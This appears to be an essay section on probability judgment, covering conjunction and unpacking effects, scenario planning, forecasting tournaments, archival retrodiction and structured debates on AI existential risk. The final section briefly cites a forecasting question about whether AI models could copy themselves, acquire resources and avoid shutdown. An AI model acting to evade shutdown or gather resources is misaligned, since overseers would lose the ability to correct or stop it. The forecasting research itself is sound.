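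Choosing between the whole and the parts therefore requires evidence other than the expert's own probabilities. A researcher could test the two ways of asking on facts that historians don't yet know. Before an archive released a batch of cabinet papers, for example, half the historians could estimate the chance that a given paper recommended using force of any kind, and the other half could estimate the chance of each kind of force separately. With enough papers, the researcher could then see whether the single estimates were too low or the separate estimates added up to too much. The same test could compare foxes with hedgehogs. *Predicting The Past* says it is still unclear which group judges the unknown past better.

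## When added detail raises a probability judgment and when it lowers it

Tetlock and Lebow's specialists judged the missile crisis about the same after twelve what-ifs as after three, so that experiment couldn't settle whether adding detail to a single story makes it more convincing. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested this more directly in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work.

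One group of forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the superpowers would suspend relations. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, but the second group's average estimate was 0.47 percent, compared with 0.14 percent for the first group.

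These are geometric means, which suit a scale whose steps are multiples. The forecasters chose among nine categories, and both averages fall between two neighboring ones, 0.1 and 0.5 percent. Adding Poland moved the average answer by less than one step, which more than tripled the probability only because the steps at the bottom of the scale are such large multiples. Chance would rarely produce the difference (p < 0.01), but it amounts to a third of a percentage point.

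No forecaster in this experiment contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version. Someone who had not connected Poland with a break in relations could reasonably raise their estimate on reading about it, in which case the group that had overlooked the connection was mistaken. But Poland was already prominent in July 1982, seven months after its government had imposed martial law. The question might have reminded analysts of a route to a crisis, but they can't have learned much from it. Neither event happened in 1983, but a single year can't show whether 1 in 200 or 1 in 700 was nearer the truth.

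Tversky and Kahneman ran similar tests with other outcomes. They asked the forecasters about oil and students in British Columbia about a flood.

| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Outcome alone | Cause and outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% | 3.4 |
| US oil consumption falls 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% | 1.6 |
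| Flood drowns more than 1,000 people in North America | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% | 1.4 |

They suggest that the oil story had a smaller effect because anyone asked about a large drop in consumption thinks of prices at once. An added cause raises a probability judgment most when it is plausible but doesn't come to mind unprompted. In another problem, students read about a businessman with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation. 23 percent thought he was more likely to have killed an employee than to be a drug addict. The figure was 50 percent when the statement added that he had killed the employee to stop him from talking to the police.

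Adding a cause may raise a probability judgment because people find it easier to judge how likely an outcome is given the cause than how likely the two are together, and their answer to the easier question raises their answer to the harder one. In one survey, students estimated the share of men who had had a heart attack and the share who were both over 55 and had had one. Those who mistakenly put the second share higher estimated it at 45 percent on average. A separate group, asked what share of men over 55 had had a heart attack, said 59 percent. So the students who made the error hadn't simply answered the easier question, though it may have raised their estimates.

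### Doctors and sports fans

Expert knowledge does little to stop people from judging two things together more probable than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 internists short case descriptions, such as a woman with a blood clot in the lung, and asked them to rank possible symptoms by probability. Partial paralysis is very unusual in such a patient, while shortness of breath is typical. Across five cases, an average of 91 percent of the doctors ranked the unusual symptom combined with a typical one as more probable than the unusual symptom alone.

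Of the 62 doctors the researchers asked, 60 said they had not taken "partial paralysis" to mean partial paralysis alone, a reading that would have made their ranking reasonable. When another 24 doctors were confronted with their own answers, most seemed surprised and dismayed, a reaction that people don't usually have when they've misread a question.

People made the same error when predicting sports results. In October 1980, after Björn Borg had won his fifth Wimbledon title in a row, 93 people ranked the likelihood of possible results if he reached the 1981 final. Because a comeback fit their idea of Borg better than a bad start did, 72 percent thought he was more likely to lose the first set and win the match than to lose the first set.

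All these cases join events with "and". The historians and missile-crisis specialists instead divided a class into parts joined by "or". The closest comparison is *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, by Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995). In its first study, 59 hospital doctors at Stanford read about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right abdomen. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list, which added appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease and kept "none of the above" for the rest. Doctors with the short list gave everything other than gastroenteritis and ectopic pregnancy a probability of 50 percent, while those with the long list gave it a total of 69 percent.

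The doctors knew that their answers had to add up to 100 percent, so the extra 19 points came out of the other two diagnoses. Their estimate for gastroenteritis fell from 31 percent to 16. Tetlock and Lebow's experts, by contrast, let the total rise. Requiring a fixed total therefore hides the effect of dividing a category into parts, but doesn't remove it.

In a second study, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a 67-year-old man admitted with a heart attack, and each judged the probability of only one of four outcomes. On average, they gave death in the hospital 14 percent, death later within a year 26 percent, survival for one to ten years 55 percent, and survival beyond ten years 69 percent. These averages total 164 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 134 to 194. The physicians knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes, so they had no reason to think the researchers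 had singled theirs out as likely.

The excess disappeared when there were only two outcomes. Half of a group of 149 medical students in Toronto judged the chance that the same patient would survive his hospital stay, and the other half judged the chance that he would die during it. Their average estimates were 78 and 21 percent, which add up to 99 percent.

Redelmeier and colleagues also tried to show that listing possibilities changes what doctors do. Another 148 students read about a woman with a fever, a headache and a long history of lupus. Thirty-two percent of those who read a list of five possible diagnoses recommended a brain scan, compared with 20 percent of those who read only that she might have sinusitis. This evidence is weaker because, with 74 students in each group, the 12-point difference has a margin of error of about 14 points. The reported p-value below 0.05 fits a one-sided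 test but not a two-sided one.

### Why separate estimates add up to too much

According to support theory, naming a possibility can raise its judged probability by reminding people of it or by leading them to give it more weight. The effect in the Stanford study probably came more from added weight than from reminding, because pain in the lower right abdomen is the classic sign of appendicitis and few doctors would forget to consider it.

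Memory clearly matters in some tasks, though. Tversky and Kahneman gave students a minute to list seven-letter words. Those looking for words ending in "ing" found 6.4 on average, while those looking for words with "n" as the sixth letter found 2.9, even though every seven-letter "ing" word has "n" as its sixth letter. Other students estimated how many of each a few pages of a novel would contain. Their median estimates were 13.4 for "ing" words and 4.7 for words with "n" sixth, so the words that came to mind more easily also seemed more common.

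Craig Fox and Robert Clemen proposed a different explanation in 2005, called partition dependence. In their account, people start by giving every listed option an equal share of the probability, then adjust too little for what they know. The Stanford doctors' answers can be compared with equal shares. The figures for ectopic pregnancy are 100 percent minus the other answers.

| Diagnosis | Short list: equal share | Short list: answer | Long list: equal share | Long list: answer |
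|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gastroenteritis | 33% | 31% | 17% | 16% |
| Ectopic pregnancy | 33% | 19% | 17% | 15% |
| Everything else | 33% | 50% | 67% | 69% |

The answers to the long list are very close to equal shares. That doesn't prove the doctors started from equal shares, since averages can also even out when doctors disagree about which diagnosis is most likely. The answers to the short list are further from equal shares, because the doctors evidently knew that two diagnoses left out many possibilities.

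When people judge one outcome at a time, the natural options are that it happens or that it doesn't, so an equal split gives each 50 percent. If people's judgments shift toward 50 percent, their total shifts toward 200 percent across four separate questions and toward 100 percent across two. The physicians' total of 164 percent and the students' total of 99 percent fit this explanation, but they fit support theory equally well.

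Random error is another possible reason that separate estimates add up to too much. An estimate can't go below zero, so errors about a small probability can raise it further than they can lower it. Suppose the correct estimate for each of six outcomes is 4 percent, and people err by 10 points in either direction equally often. Half will write 14 percent, and the rest will write zero because they can't write −6. The average is 7 percent, so the six estimates add up to 42 percent instead of 24. If the same people judged the six outcomes together with the same error, they would write 34 or 14 percent, which averages to the correct 24.

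The hospital results are hard to explain by random error. For four outcomes that each deserved 25 percent to total 164, the average answer would have to be 41. That would take errors of about 57 points in either direction, with half of the physicians saying 82 percent and half saying zero, the lowest possible answer. Random error also can't explain the forecasters' answers about Poland. If errors are equally large in both versions, they may narrow the gap between the likelier event and the less likely one, but they won't give the less likely one the higher rating. Equal shares don't explain that result either, because each group judged a single event that would either happen or not. The best explanation for Poland is still that the invasion gave people a reason to expect the suspension.

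### What each explanation predicts for the missile crisis

The specialists who judged violence in the missile crisis as six separate possibilities gave probabilities that totaled 118 or 138 percent, depending on their need for closure. If dividing violence into kinds brings more evidence to mind, judged probability should rise most for the kinds experts would otherwise neglect, perhaps including fighting outside the Caribbean. Each further division should add less, because the new parts would bring up the same facts again.

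If the experts started from equal shares, the effect would depend on how they saw the task. An expert who treated peace and the six kinds of violence as one list of seven would start with 14 percent for peace and 86 percent for violence. This would raise violence at the expense of peace and keep the total at 100. An expert who treated each as a separate yes-or-no question would start each at 50 percent, which would pull the total toward 350. The experts' actual totals went between 7 and 15 percent of the way from 100 to 350, whereas the Tel Aviv physicians' total went 64 percent of the way from 100 to 200. The pull toward 50 percent would therefore have to be much weaker in the historical task, which is possible because Tetlock and Lebow's experts judged all the parts, while each physician judged only one.

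Random error is a more plausible explanation here than in the hospital case. If each part's probability should have been 4 percent, errors of about 9 points in either direction would produce the 14-point rise among experts with a high need for closure, and errors of about 13 points would produce the 26-point rise among the others. Experts filling in dozens of boxes about an event that nobody can observe could easily be that inconsistent.

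The experts' individual answers would help distinguish these explanations. Random errors raise the average of a small estimate but mostly don't change the median, the middle answer. If the median answers for the six parts added up to about the median for violence as a whole, error would be the likely cause. A new experiment could also split one part without suggesting anything new, for example by dividing "fewer than 100 deaths" into "fewer than 50" and "50 to 99". The extra box should raise the total for violence if experts tend to divide probability equally among the boxes, but it should make little difference if they rely on evidence.

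With only two outcomes, all three explanations predict that the judged probabilities will total about 100 percent, as the Toronto students' did. The experts' first answers about peace and war totaled 119 percent, which none of the explanations accounts for in its simple form.

Basketball fans, another group with real knowledge, also gave probabilities that added up to more when the possibilities were split into more parts. Fox asked fans about the eight teams left in the NBA playoffs. The probabilities they gave for each team winning the championship added up to about 240 percent when they judged one team at a time. The same fans' probabilities for which of the two conferences the winner would come from added up to about 100 percent.

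### Untypical examples

Listing examples of a category doesn't always raise its judged probability. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, varied how typical the listed examples were. Typical examples didn't change the category's judged probability, and atypical ones lowered it. Support theory as it stands can't explain the decrease, because it implies that naming parts of a category never reduces the support for it.

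*Diversity Effects in Probability Judgment* gives the example of death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease". People judge this less likely than death from disease, even though both descriptions cover every disease. One explanation is that they read "any other disease" too narrowly. A list that includes cirrhosis but not cancer may suggest more diseases like cirrhosis. Similarly, an expert asked about the missile crisis turning violent "through a collision at sea, a radar fault, or in any other way" might think mainly of accidents and forget that Kennedy's advisers were proposing an air strike.

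This doesn't contradict the results from Stanford or Tel Aviv, because Sloman and colleagues asked for one probability for a whole list, while the doctors in those studies judged each item separately. The historians also judged items separately, and their lists had no catch-all to misread. Separate judgments can also be too low rather than too high. *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, by Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, reports conditions in which the parts add up to less than 100 percent. The researchers trace both kinds of error to the evidence people gather. If so, someone who knows almost nothing about any of the options might find little evidence for each one and rate them all too low.

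Shafir, Smith and Osherson (1990), in *Typicality and reasoning fallacies*, had some people rate how typical a described person was of a category, and others rate how likely the person was to belong to it. The more typical the first group found the person, the higher the probability the second group gave. A typical detail joined to a story by "and" can therefore make the story seem likelier, but the same detail may add nothing as an example in a list joined by "or", since people were already thinking of it.

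### Comparing the versions and multiplying the steps

Many people still make the error when they see the short and long versions side by side, which surprised Tversky and Kahneman. Their best-known problem describes Linda, a 31-year-old philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Of 142 students who had to choose which was more likely, 85 percent chose "bank teller and active feminist" over "bank teller". When another group bet on one of the two descriptions for an imagined prize of $10, 56 percent still chose the longer one.

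Training helped only when the comparison was obvious. In a ranking task that mixed the two statements in with six others, doctoral students who had taken advanced statistics courses did about as badly as beginners. When graduate students with some statistics training rated the statements in a format that made the comparison easier to see, 36 percent made the error. Outside a laboratory, people seldom see both versions, and a reader of a detailed forecast usually has to come up with the shorter one unaided.

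Changing the wording of a question can reduce the error more than training does. In the heart-attack problem, 65 percent of students made the error when the question asked for percentages. That fell to 31 percent when they first had to estimate the share of men over 55, and to 25 percent when the question instead asked how many of 100 men fitted each description. With both changes, 11 percent made the error.

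The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that many such biases disappear when questions use frequencies instead of probabilities. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, is sympathetic to Gigerenzer's program but much less so to the attempt to discredit the earlier findings. The heart-attack figures suggest why. Asking about numbers of men removed most of the errors, but one student in four still made them. The method is also harder to apply to a single event. A historian who imagines a hundred crises like the one in October 1962 must first decide what counts as a similar crisis.

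Explicit multiplication prevents the error, because a product of probabilities can't be larger than any of its factors. Suppose a forecaster in 1982 gave an invasion of Poland a 1 percent chance, and a suspension of relations a 30 percent chance if the invasion happened. The two together would then have a 0.3 percent chance. A suspension for any reason must be at least that likely, so an estimate of 0.14 percent for the suspension alone would be too low. In this case, working through the story would raise the forecaster's estimate for the suspension without inflating the estimate for the story itself.

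Detail can still affect the estimates being multiplied. If a judge should give each of four steps a 50 percent chance but gives each 60 percent because the story describes it so well, the combined estimate will be about 13 percent instead of about 6. Even so, multiplying guards against a mistake that Tversky and Kahneman associate with plans. People tend to judge the success of a plan with several likely steps as more probable than an equally likely failure that could happen in many unlikely ways.

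## Whether imagining alternatives makes judgment more accurate

Nobody knows how likely the Cuban missile crisis was to turn violent, so Tetlock and Lebow couldn't test whether imagining other endings brought experts closer to the truth. Forecasts allow that test because their outcomes eventually become known. Chapter 7 of *Expert Political Judgment* describes how Tetlock had political experts imagine several futures in detail, some about the breakup of Canada and some about the Japanese economy, and compared the probabilities they gave before and after.

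He borrowed the method from consultants who sell it to businesses as a remedy for overconfidence. Their clients write complete stories about several possible futures and work out what could cause each one. According to *Mind Wide Open*, Caplan's review of the chapter, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100 percent before the exercise. Afterward they rated every outcome as more likely, and their probabilities for Canada added up to 158 percent on average. Their forecasts became less accurate because they had raised their estimates for events that never happened.

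Foxes who specialized in the subject made this error most, while hedgehogs tended to dismiss the stranger stories and largely avoided it. This is the opposite of the book's main finding, that foxes forecast better than hedgehogs. Caplan's review gives only one average total for all the experts, so it doesn't show how large the gap between the two types was.

The total for Canada was higher than any of the average totals Tetlock and Lebow found when experts judged alternatives to the past in parts, which ranged from 118 to 141 percent. Full stories may inflate probabilities more than short labels such as "local, conventional, more than 100 deaths" do, but this comparison doesn't establish that because the subjects and the number of parts also differed.

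### Why knowledge made the error worse

In one of Tetlock's examples, Quebec secedes, the rest of Canada fragments, the Maritime provinces cling to Ontario, and Alberta flirts with the United States. An expert might give Quebec a 30 percent chance of leaving, and give the later steps 20, 50 and 30 percent, each assuming the earlier ones have happened. The whole story has a probability of 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.9 percent. If the expert instead writes 5 percent because the story seems so coherent, the error is about four points, but ten such errors would add 41 points to the total probability.

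A specialist's knowledge makes this mistake easier to make. Someone who knows about Alberta's oil revenues and its old quarrels with Ottawa can give a good reason for every step, while an amateur soon runs out of reasons. A fox also has no single theory that rules the stories out, whereas a hedgehog who believes that prosperous democracies don't break up can dismiss all ten.

That doesn't mean the hedgehogs judged the stories well. Refusing to consider unusual outcomes helps a forecaster whenever nothing unusual happens, whatever the reason for refusing. But Czechoslovakia split into two countries at the end of 1992, and an expert who had dismissed every story about a split would have done badly.

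### How much of the damage depended on luck

Incoherent probabilities are an error however events turn out, but raising the probability of Quebec's secession is a mistake only if the new estimate was too high given what people knew at the time. Canada's survival is weak evidence that the estimate was too high, because Quebec's 1995 referendum was so close.

The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, helps separate the two problems. It squares the difference between the forecast and what happened (1 for the outcome that occurred, 0 for the others) for each possible outcome, then adds up the squares. Lower scores are better. The expert in this table is invented, and only the total of 158 percent is real.

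| | Before the exercise | After the exercise | After, with the excess removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada holds together | 70% | 75% | 60.5% |
| Only Quebec leaves | 15% | 40% | 25.5% |
| The rest splits into new countries | 10% | 28% | 13.5% |
| Some provinces join the United States | 5% | 15% | 0.5% |
| Total | 100% | 158% | 100% |
| Brier score if Canada holds together | 0.125 | 0.323 | 0.239 |
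| Brier score if only Quebec leaves | 1.225 | 1.023 | 0.939 |

The last column subtracts a quarter of the 58-point excess from each estimate. This improves the score by 0.084 in both cases, as it would for the other two outcomes, and the expert could have made this correction without knowing anything more about Canada. In general, if n estimates add up to 1 + e, subtracting e/n from each lowers the Brier score by e²/n, provided none of them falls below zero.

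Apart from the excess over 100 percent, whether the exercise worsened the expert's score depended on whether Quebec left Canada. If Canada holds together, the score is 0.239 with the excess removed, still worse than the 0.125 before the exercise. If Quebec had left, the exercise would have improved the score, even with the probabilities adding up to 158 percent.

The exercise is good evidence that imagining detailed futures can make people's probabilities incoherent, even if they were coherent an hour earlier. It is weaker evidence that the experts became too worried about secession, because it covered only two subjects, Canada and Japan, and the outcomes within each are closely related. Alberta, for example, would have been very unlikely to join the United States if Quebec had stayed in Canada.

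### What scenario planners say their stories are for

Defenders of scenario planning can reply that it was never meant to produce accurate probabilities. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) contrasts it with forecasting, which treats the future as a set of separate events and gives each a probability. According to the article, scenarios are more useful when a situation has no clear precedent, as at the start of the nuclear age. Herman Kahn, a futurist who wrote about nuclear war, thought scenarios could supply "ersatz experience", a substitute for the history that planners lack.

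This defense is reasonable when preparation is cheap. Suppose the managers of a company with a factory in Quebec have never considered what secession would do to its contracts. If a $20,000 legal review would save the company $2 million after secession, the review is worth buying as long as the probability of secession is above 1 percent. The managers needed the story to think of the review, but the review is worth buying whether they put that probability at 10 percent or 30.

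Other decisions depend on the probability. For example, moving production might cost the company $1 million but save it $8 million if Quebec leaves. The move is then worthwhile only if the probability of Quebec leaving is above 12.5 percent. Managers who raise their estimate from 10 to 30 percent because of a vivid story will spend the money. If 10 percent was right, they lose $200,000 on average. The consultants Caplan describes can't use this defense either, because they promise to reduce overconfidence, and overconfidence is an error in judging probabilities.

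In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2021) propose combining the two approaches by having planners write plausible futures and forecasters then judge how likely each one is. Some evidence suggests this can work. From 2011 to 2015, Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran the Good Judgment Project, a team of volunteers in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies.

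Some of the volunteers learned probabilistic reasoning, such as starting from how often similar events have happened. Others learned to develop scenarios by questioning their assumptions and considering the best and worst cases. Collins reports in *Better forecasting* that each kind of training improved accuracy by about 10 percent. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report in *Developing expert political judgment* that forecasters who took a training course of less than an hour were 6 to 11 percent more accurate than those who had no such training.

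These improvements are in Brier scores, which square the errors, so a 10 percent gain reduces the typical error by only about 5 percent. Still, the gains appeared in all four years of the series, so luck is a less likely explanation than for Canada and Japan.

The scenario training also taught volunteers that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100 percent. That rule alone would have prevented the incoherence in Tetlock's earlier exercise. But it can't explain the whole benefit, because the Stanford doctors who had to keep their totals at 100 percent still gave more probability to whatever the list divided most finely. Considering assumptions and worst cases may have helped too, or the volunteers may have put more effort into each question. The training combined all these elements, so the tournament doesn't show which mattered.

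### Scoring counterfactuals in a simulated world

In the class that Edge published, Tetlock said that people's skill at forecasting correlates with how they think about ways history could have gone. A correlation doesn't show whether practice with counterfactuals improves judgment. To test that, researchers need counterfactual questions with correct answers.

In 2010 the political scientist Ian Lustick argued in the journal *Critical Review* that computer simulation can generate many more alternative histories than a scholar working alone can imagine. A simulation also applies its rules consistently, which would keep a historian from treating accidents as important in one case and trivial in the next.

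A simulation makes the connecting principle explicit but can't confirm it, because someone has to write that principle into the rules. In a model of Europe in 1914, the rules would have to specify how governments respond to a rival's mobilization, which historians disagree about. A believer in the balance of power and a skeptic would write different rules and get different histories. Running each model ten thousand times would show precisely what each theory implies, but not which theory is right.

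Tetlock replied to Lustick in the same journal and later worked with simulated worlds himself, in a program that avoids the problem by asking about the simulation instead of Europe. IARPA announced the program in August 2017 in its *Proposers Day Notification for Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*. Intelligence agencies constantly draw lessons from their failures, for example that analysts would have avoided a mistake if they had considered more hypotheses. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* points out that each such lesson is a counterfactual, and that hardly any research had measured how often these lessons are correct.

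FOCUS used the strategy game Civilization V, in which invented versions of historical peoples build cities, trade and fight. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, an interview with Nathan Labenz, Tetlock explained the choice by pointing to features that also make real history hard to understand. The game is complex, early events constrain later ones, and chance plays a part. Unlike real history, it provides the data to check a counterfactual. Teams competed to judge, for example, whether the Incas and the Swedes would go to war. They had to be careful about using their knowledge of the real world, because the game has its own logic.

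IARPA reports that hundreds of people made predictions in the simulations and that the program improved analysts' ability to learn from the past, but it gives no figures for the improvement. It also doesn't appear to have published a comparison of the methods that teams tried, although individual researchers may have used the data elsewhere. For now, the claim of success is only the sponsor's description of its own program.

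In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) used Freeciv, a free game modeled on the same series, mainly to test AI systems. They saved a game at turn 60, copied it, and changed one thing in the copy, such as giving a civilization 500 gold or making it a republic. They then let the altered game continue and compared forecasts of what would happen in it with the result.

Changing the game directly gives different information from watching which civilizations become republics on their own. Civilizations that become republics may already be richer or more advanced, so something other than the change of government could explain their later success. Historians who compare crises usually can only observe what happened, without being able to change the conditions.

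In the human part of the project, ten people answered 24 questions about two games, and their combined forecasts scored about the same as spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. They forecast how ordinary games would continue, not altered ones, so the trial does not test how well people judge counterfactuals. Lee and colleagues present it only as a check that people can do the task.

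Running an altered game once shows only one of its possible outcomes. If war breaks out in that run, a forecaster who gave war a 30 percent chance may still have been right. Lee and colleagues suggest running the same starting position many times with different random events and scoring forecasts against how often each outcome occurs. With 1,000 runs and a true frequency of 25 percent, the margin of error would be less than three percentage points.

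Games that can be rerun would allow an experiment that is impossible with the missile crisis. Participants could study a completed game in which two rivals came close to war but avoided it. Half would then judge the chance of any war as of some earlier turn, and the other half would judge the chances of six kinds of war separately. Because the participants would know how the game ended, they should show ordinary hindsight bias. Comparing their estimates with the frequency of war across 1,000 reruns from that turn would show whether dividing the alternatives made the estimates more accurate or made them too high.

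Lee and colleagues caution that skill at forecasting the game Freeciv may not transfer to worlds whose players adapt, because the game has fixed rules and computer opponents that follow set routines. Tetlock called the transfer from simulated worlds to the real one a "leap of faith", and said the ultimate validation would be people reasoning better about the real world afterward. A researcher could test this by training half of a group of analysts in the game, then comparing the accuracy of both halves' conditional forecasts about real events in cases where the conditions were met.

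### Predicting what unopened archives contain

Questions about real history can have checkable answers if they are about facts that nobody in the study knows yet. In *Predicting The Past*, published in the *American Historical Review* in December 2025, David James Gill, Marc Trachtenberg, Tetlock and six colleagues proposed that historians predict such facts and check how often they are right. They call these predictions retrodictions. Historians already make them without saying so. One concluded that the dispute over Britain's First World War debts to the United States had effectively ended by 1940, but documents from both countries later showed that it caused diplomatic tension for decades more.

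The least demanding of the article's four methods is to add a paragraph or online appendix to an ordinary publication, saying what further evidence should show and how confident the author is. In 2000, the political scientists Randall Schweller and William Wohlforth did something similar when they listed what Soviet documents should reveal if their explanation of Moscow's retreat at the end of the Cold War was correct. Writing down predictions doesn't test them, and the evidence may never appear. But some archives release papers on a schedule, so historians often know which files are coming. Britain's National Archives, for example, holds many government documents back for twenty years.

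In another method, historians publish their predictions just before they visit an archive or conduct interviews, so they can't adjust the predictions to fit what they find. They could still predict only what they were already almost sure of, which is why their stated confidence matters. Someone who claims 90 percent confidence and is right nine times in ten is well calibrated, but has shown more skill if most colleagues expected the opposite.

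Researchers can also check predictions in already published books against newly available documents, without waiting for more documents to be released. However, published claims are often too vague to score, and few state a level of confidence. A critic could also pick out a rival's worst guesses, so a fair test would need a rule for choosing the claims before anyone checks the documents.

The remaining method is a tournament. Organizers collect recently released documents, describe the context to historians who haven't seen them, and ask what the documents contain. The historians give probabilities and reasons, which the organizers can check against the documents. Caplan's complaint about Tetlock's forecasting questions would apply here too, because historians will look worse than they are if the organizers prefer surprising documents. Drawing documents at random from a whole release would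 be better.

A tournament is also the only one of the four likely to produce enough predictions to compare different kinds of historian. Suppose foxes' true average Brier score is 0.20 and hedgehogs' is 0.22, and the gap between the groups has a standard deviation of 0.15 across documents. A study would need predictions about roughly 440 documents, more than any single historian's appendix will contain, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if many of the documents came from the same file.

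*Predicting The Past* leaves open whether foxes or hedgehogs would judge the past more accurately. Foxes are better forecasters, but a hedgehog's broad theory might be more useful for filling gaps in a record than for predicting the future. The article suggests testing this on Eric Hobsbawm, a Marxist historian who said his worldview helped him understand the past and whose critics said it clouded his judgment. Researchers could find claims in his work that went beyond the evidence of the time and check them against what has since come to light. One historian's record wouldn't settle the matter for hedgehogs in general, so the article also recommends inviting more scholars from similar traditions to tournaments.

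### Unknown facts and events that never happened

Saying what would have happened if Lenin had died early in 1917 differs from predicting what a sealed cabinet paper contains, because the paper exists and no archive holds a record of the imagined events. The article on retrodiction makes the same distinction.

The two are connected because arguments about alternative histories usually rely partly on facts. Part of Caplan's case about Lenin in *Tetlock and Counter-factual History*, for example, is that decades of studying the period turned up no other party that seriously considered a similar coup against Kerensky's government. A historian could turn this claim about the actual past into a retrodiction by predicting that the unexamined papers of the other radical parties contain no such plan.

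An invented example shows how much this would help. A historian thinks there is a 20 percent chance that another party had a plan. The historian puts the chance of a similar coup without Lenin at 40 percent if one did and 5 percent if none did. The overall probability of a coup is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 12 percent. If the papers turn up, the estimate should fall to 5 percent if they establish that nobody had a plan, or rise to 40 percent if they reveal one.

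Historians can therefore use the archive to replace the 20 percent with a fact, but not to check the 40 or the 5. Those figures depend on what a party would have done if its most dangerous rival had lost its leader, Lenin, who in fact lived. A historian with an excellent record of retrodictions has earned some trust about the 20 percent, but trusting the other two numbers assumes that skill at retrodiction carries over to judging what would have happened.

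Researchers could test that assumption in a simulated world. They could hide part of a completed game's record, then ask people both what the hidden part contains and how the game would have gone after a specific change. If the people who were best at the first task were also best at the second, retrodiction tournaments would be a more useful guide to whose counterfactuals to believe.

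## A structured debate between people who disagree about AI risk

Nobody can yet check a forecast that AI will or won't destroy civilization by 2100, whereas historians can eventually use archives to settle a claim about the past. Some well-informed people put the chance at about one in five, others at about one in a thousand. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, has run two projects that help show whether people's general theories shape these forecasts as they shaped experts' judgments of the past.

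The earlier project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either specialists in subjects such as AI and pandemics or superforecasters, people with outstanding records in previous forecasting contests. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median AI expert finally gave human extinction from AI by 2100 a 3 percent chance, and the median superforecaster 0.38 percent. Neither group persuaded the other much. Critics replied that many participants were new to the arguments and had only a few months to absorb them while also answering dozens of other questions.

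### Two months of argument

The institute answered the critics with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Tetlock was one of the researchers on the study, which ran in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had given extinction from AI less than a 1 percent chance in the tournament and had explained their reasons well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the study's researchers expected them to put the chance above 10 percent. Recruitment of the concerned group began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

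Each participant estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy under $1 trillion a year. Participants argued on a forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarized each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics also had introductory reading on AI risk and sessions with specialists who worked on it. The concerned group had no matching course in skepticism, so the project was a more thorough attempt to persuade the skeptics than to persuade the concerned group.

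| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The skeptics' median rose while their mean fell, so the group didn't move in any clear direction. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of those six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, so a comparison group that followed the news without debating might have moved just as far. The researchers later published the project as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (*Risk Analysis*, 2025).

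### Looking for events that would change their minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, near-term questions whose answers would change their estimates. The researchers chose 33 of about 250 ideas for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts of about an hour. The best question for reducing disagreement was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

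Rosenberg and colleagues work through the answers of a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Chance of such a finding | Risk of catastrophe now | Risk if METR finds it | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (skeptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

The two sides are 22.7 percentage points apart. The gap would grow to about 30 points after a positive finding and shrink to about 19 after a negative one. If the chance of a positive finding is 22 percent, a compromise between the two sides' estimates, the expected gap is about one point smaller than the present one. The project's best-known result, that its best crux would close about 5 percent of the gap, comes from this calculation.

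Even that point depends on the compromise. By Yael's figures, the expected risk after METR reports is 0.315 × 30.5 + 0.685 × 19.4, or 22.9 percent, which is Yael's starting estimate, as Bayes' rule requires. So Yael doesn't expect the gap to shrink, and it shrinks on average only because Blake thinks the alarming result is less likely. A question can be expected to bring people together only if they agree on what an event would mean while disagreeing about how likely it is, and these two groups often disagreed about the meaning.

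Someone with a very low estimate also can't consistently expect to change it much. If they give catastrophe a 0.1 percent chance, they can't consistently think there is more than a 10 percent chance that they will later believe the risk is 1 percent or higher. The 5 percent figure is therefore poor evidence that people were unwilling to change their minds.

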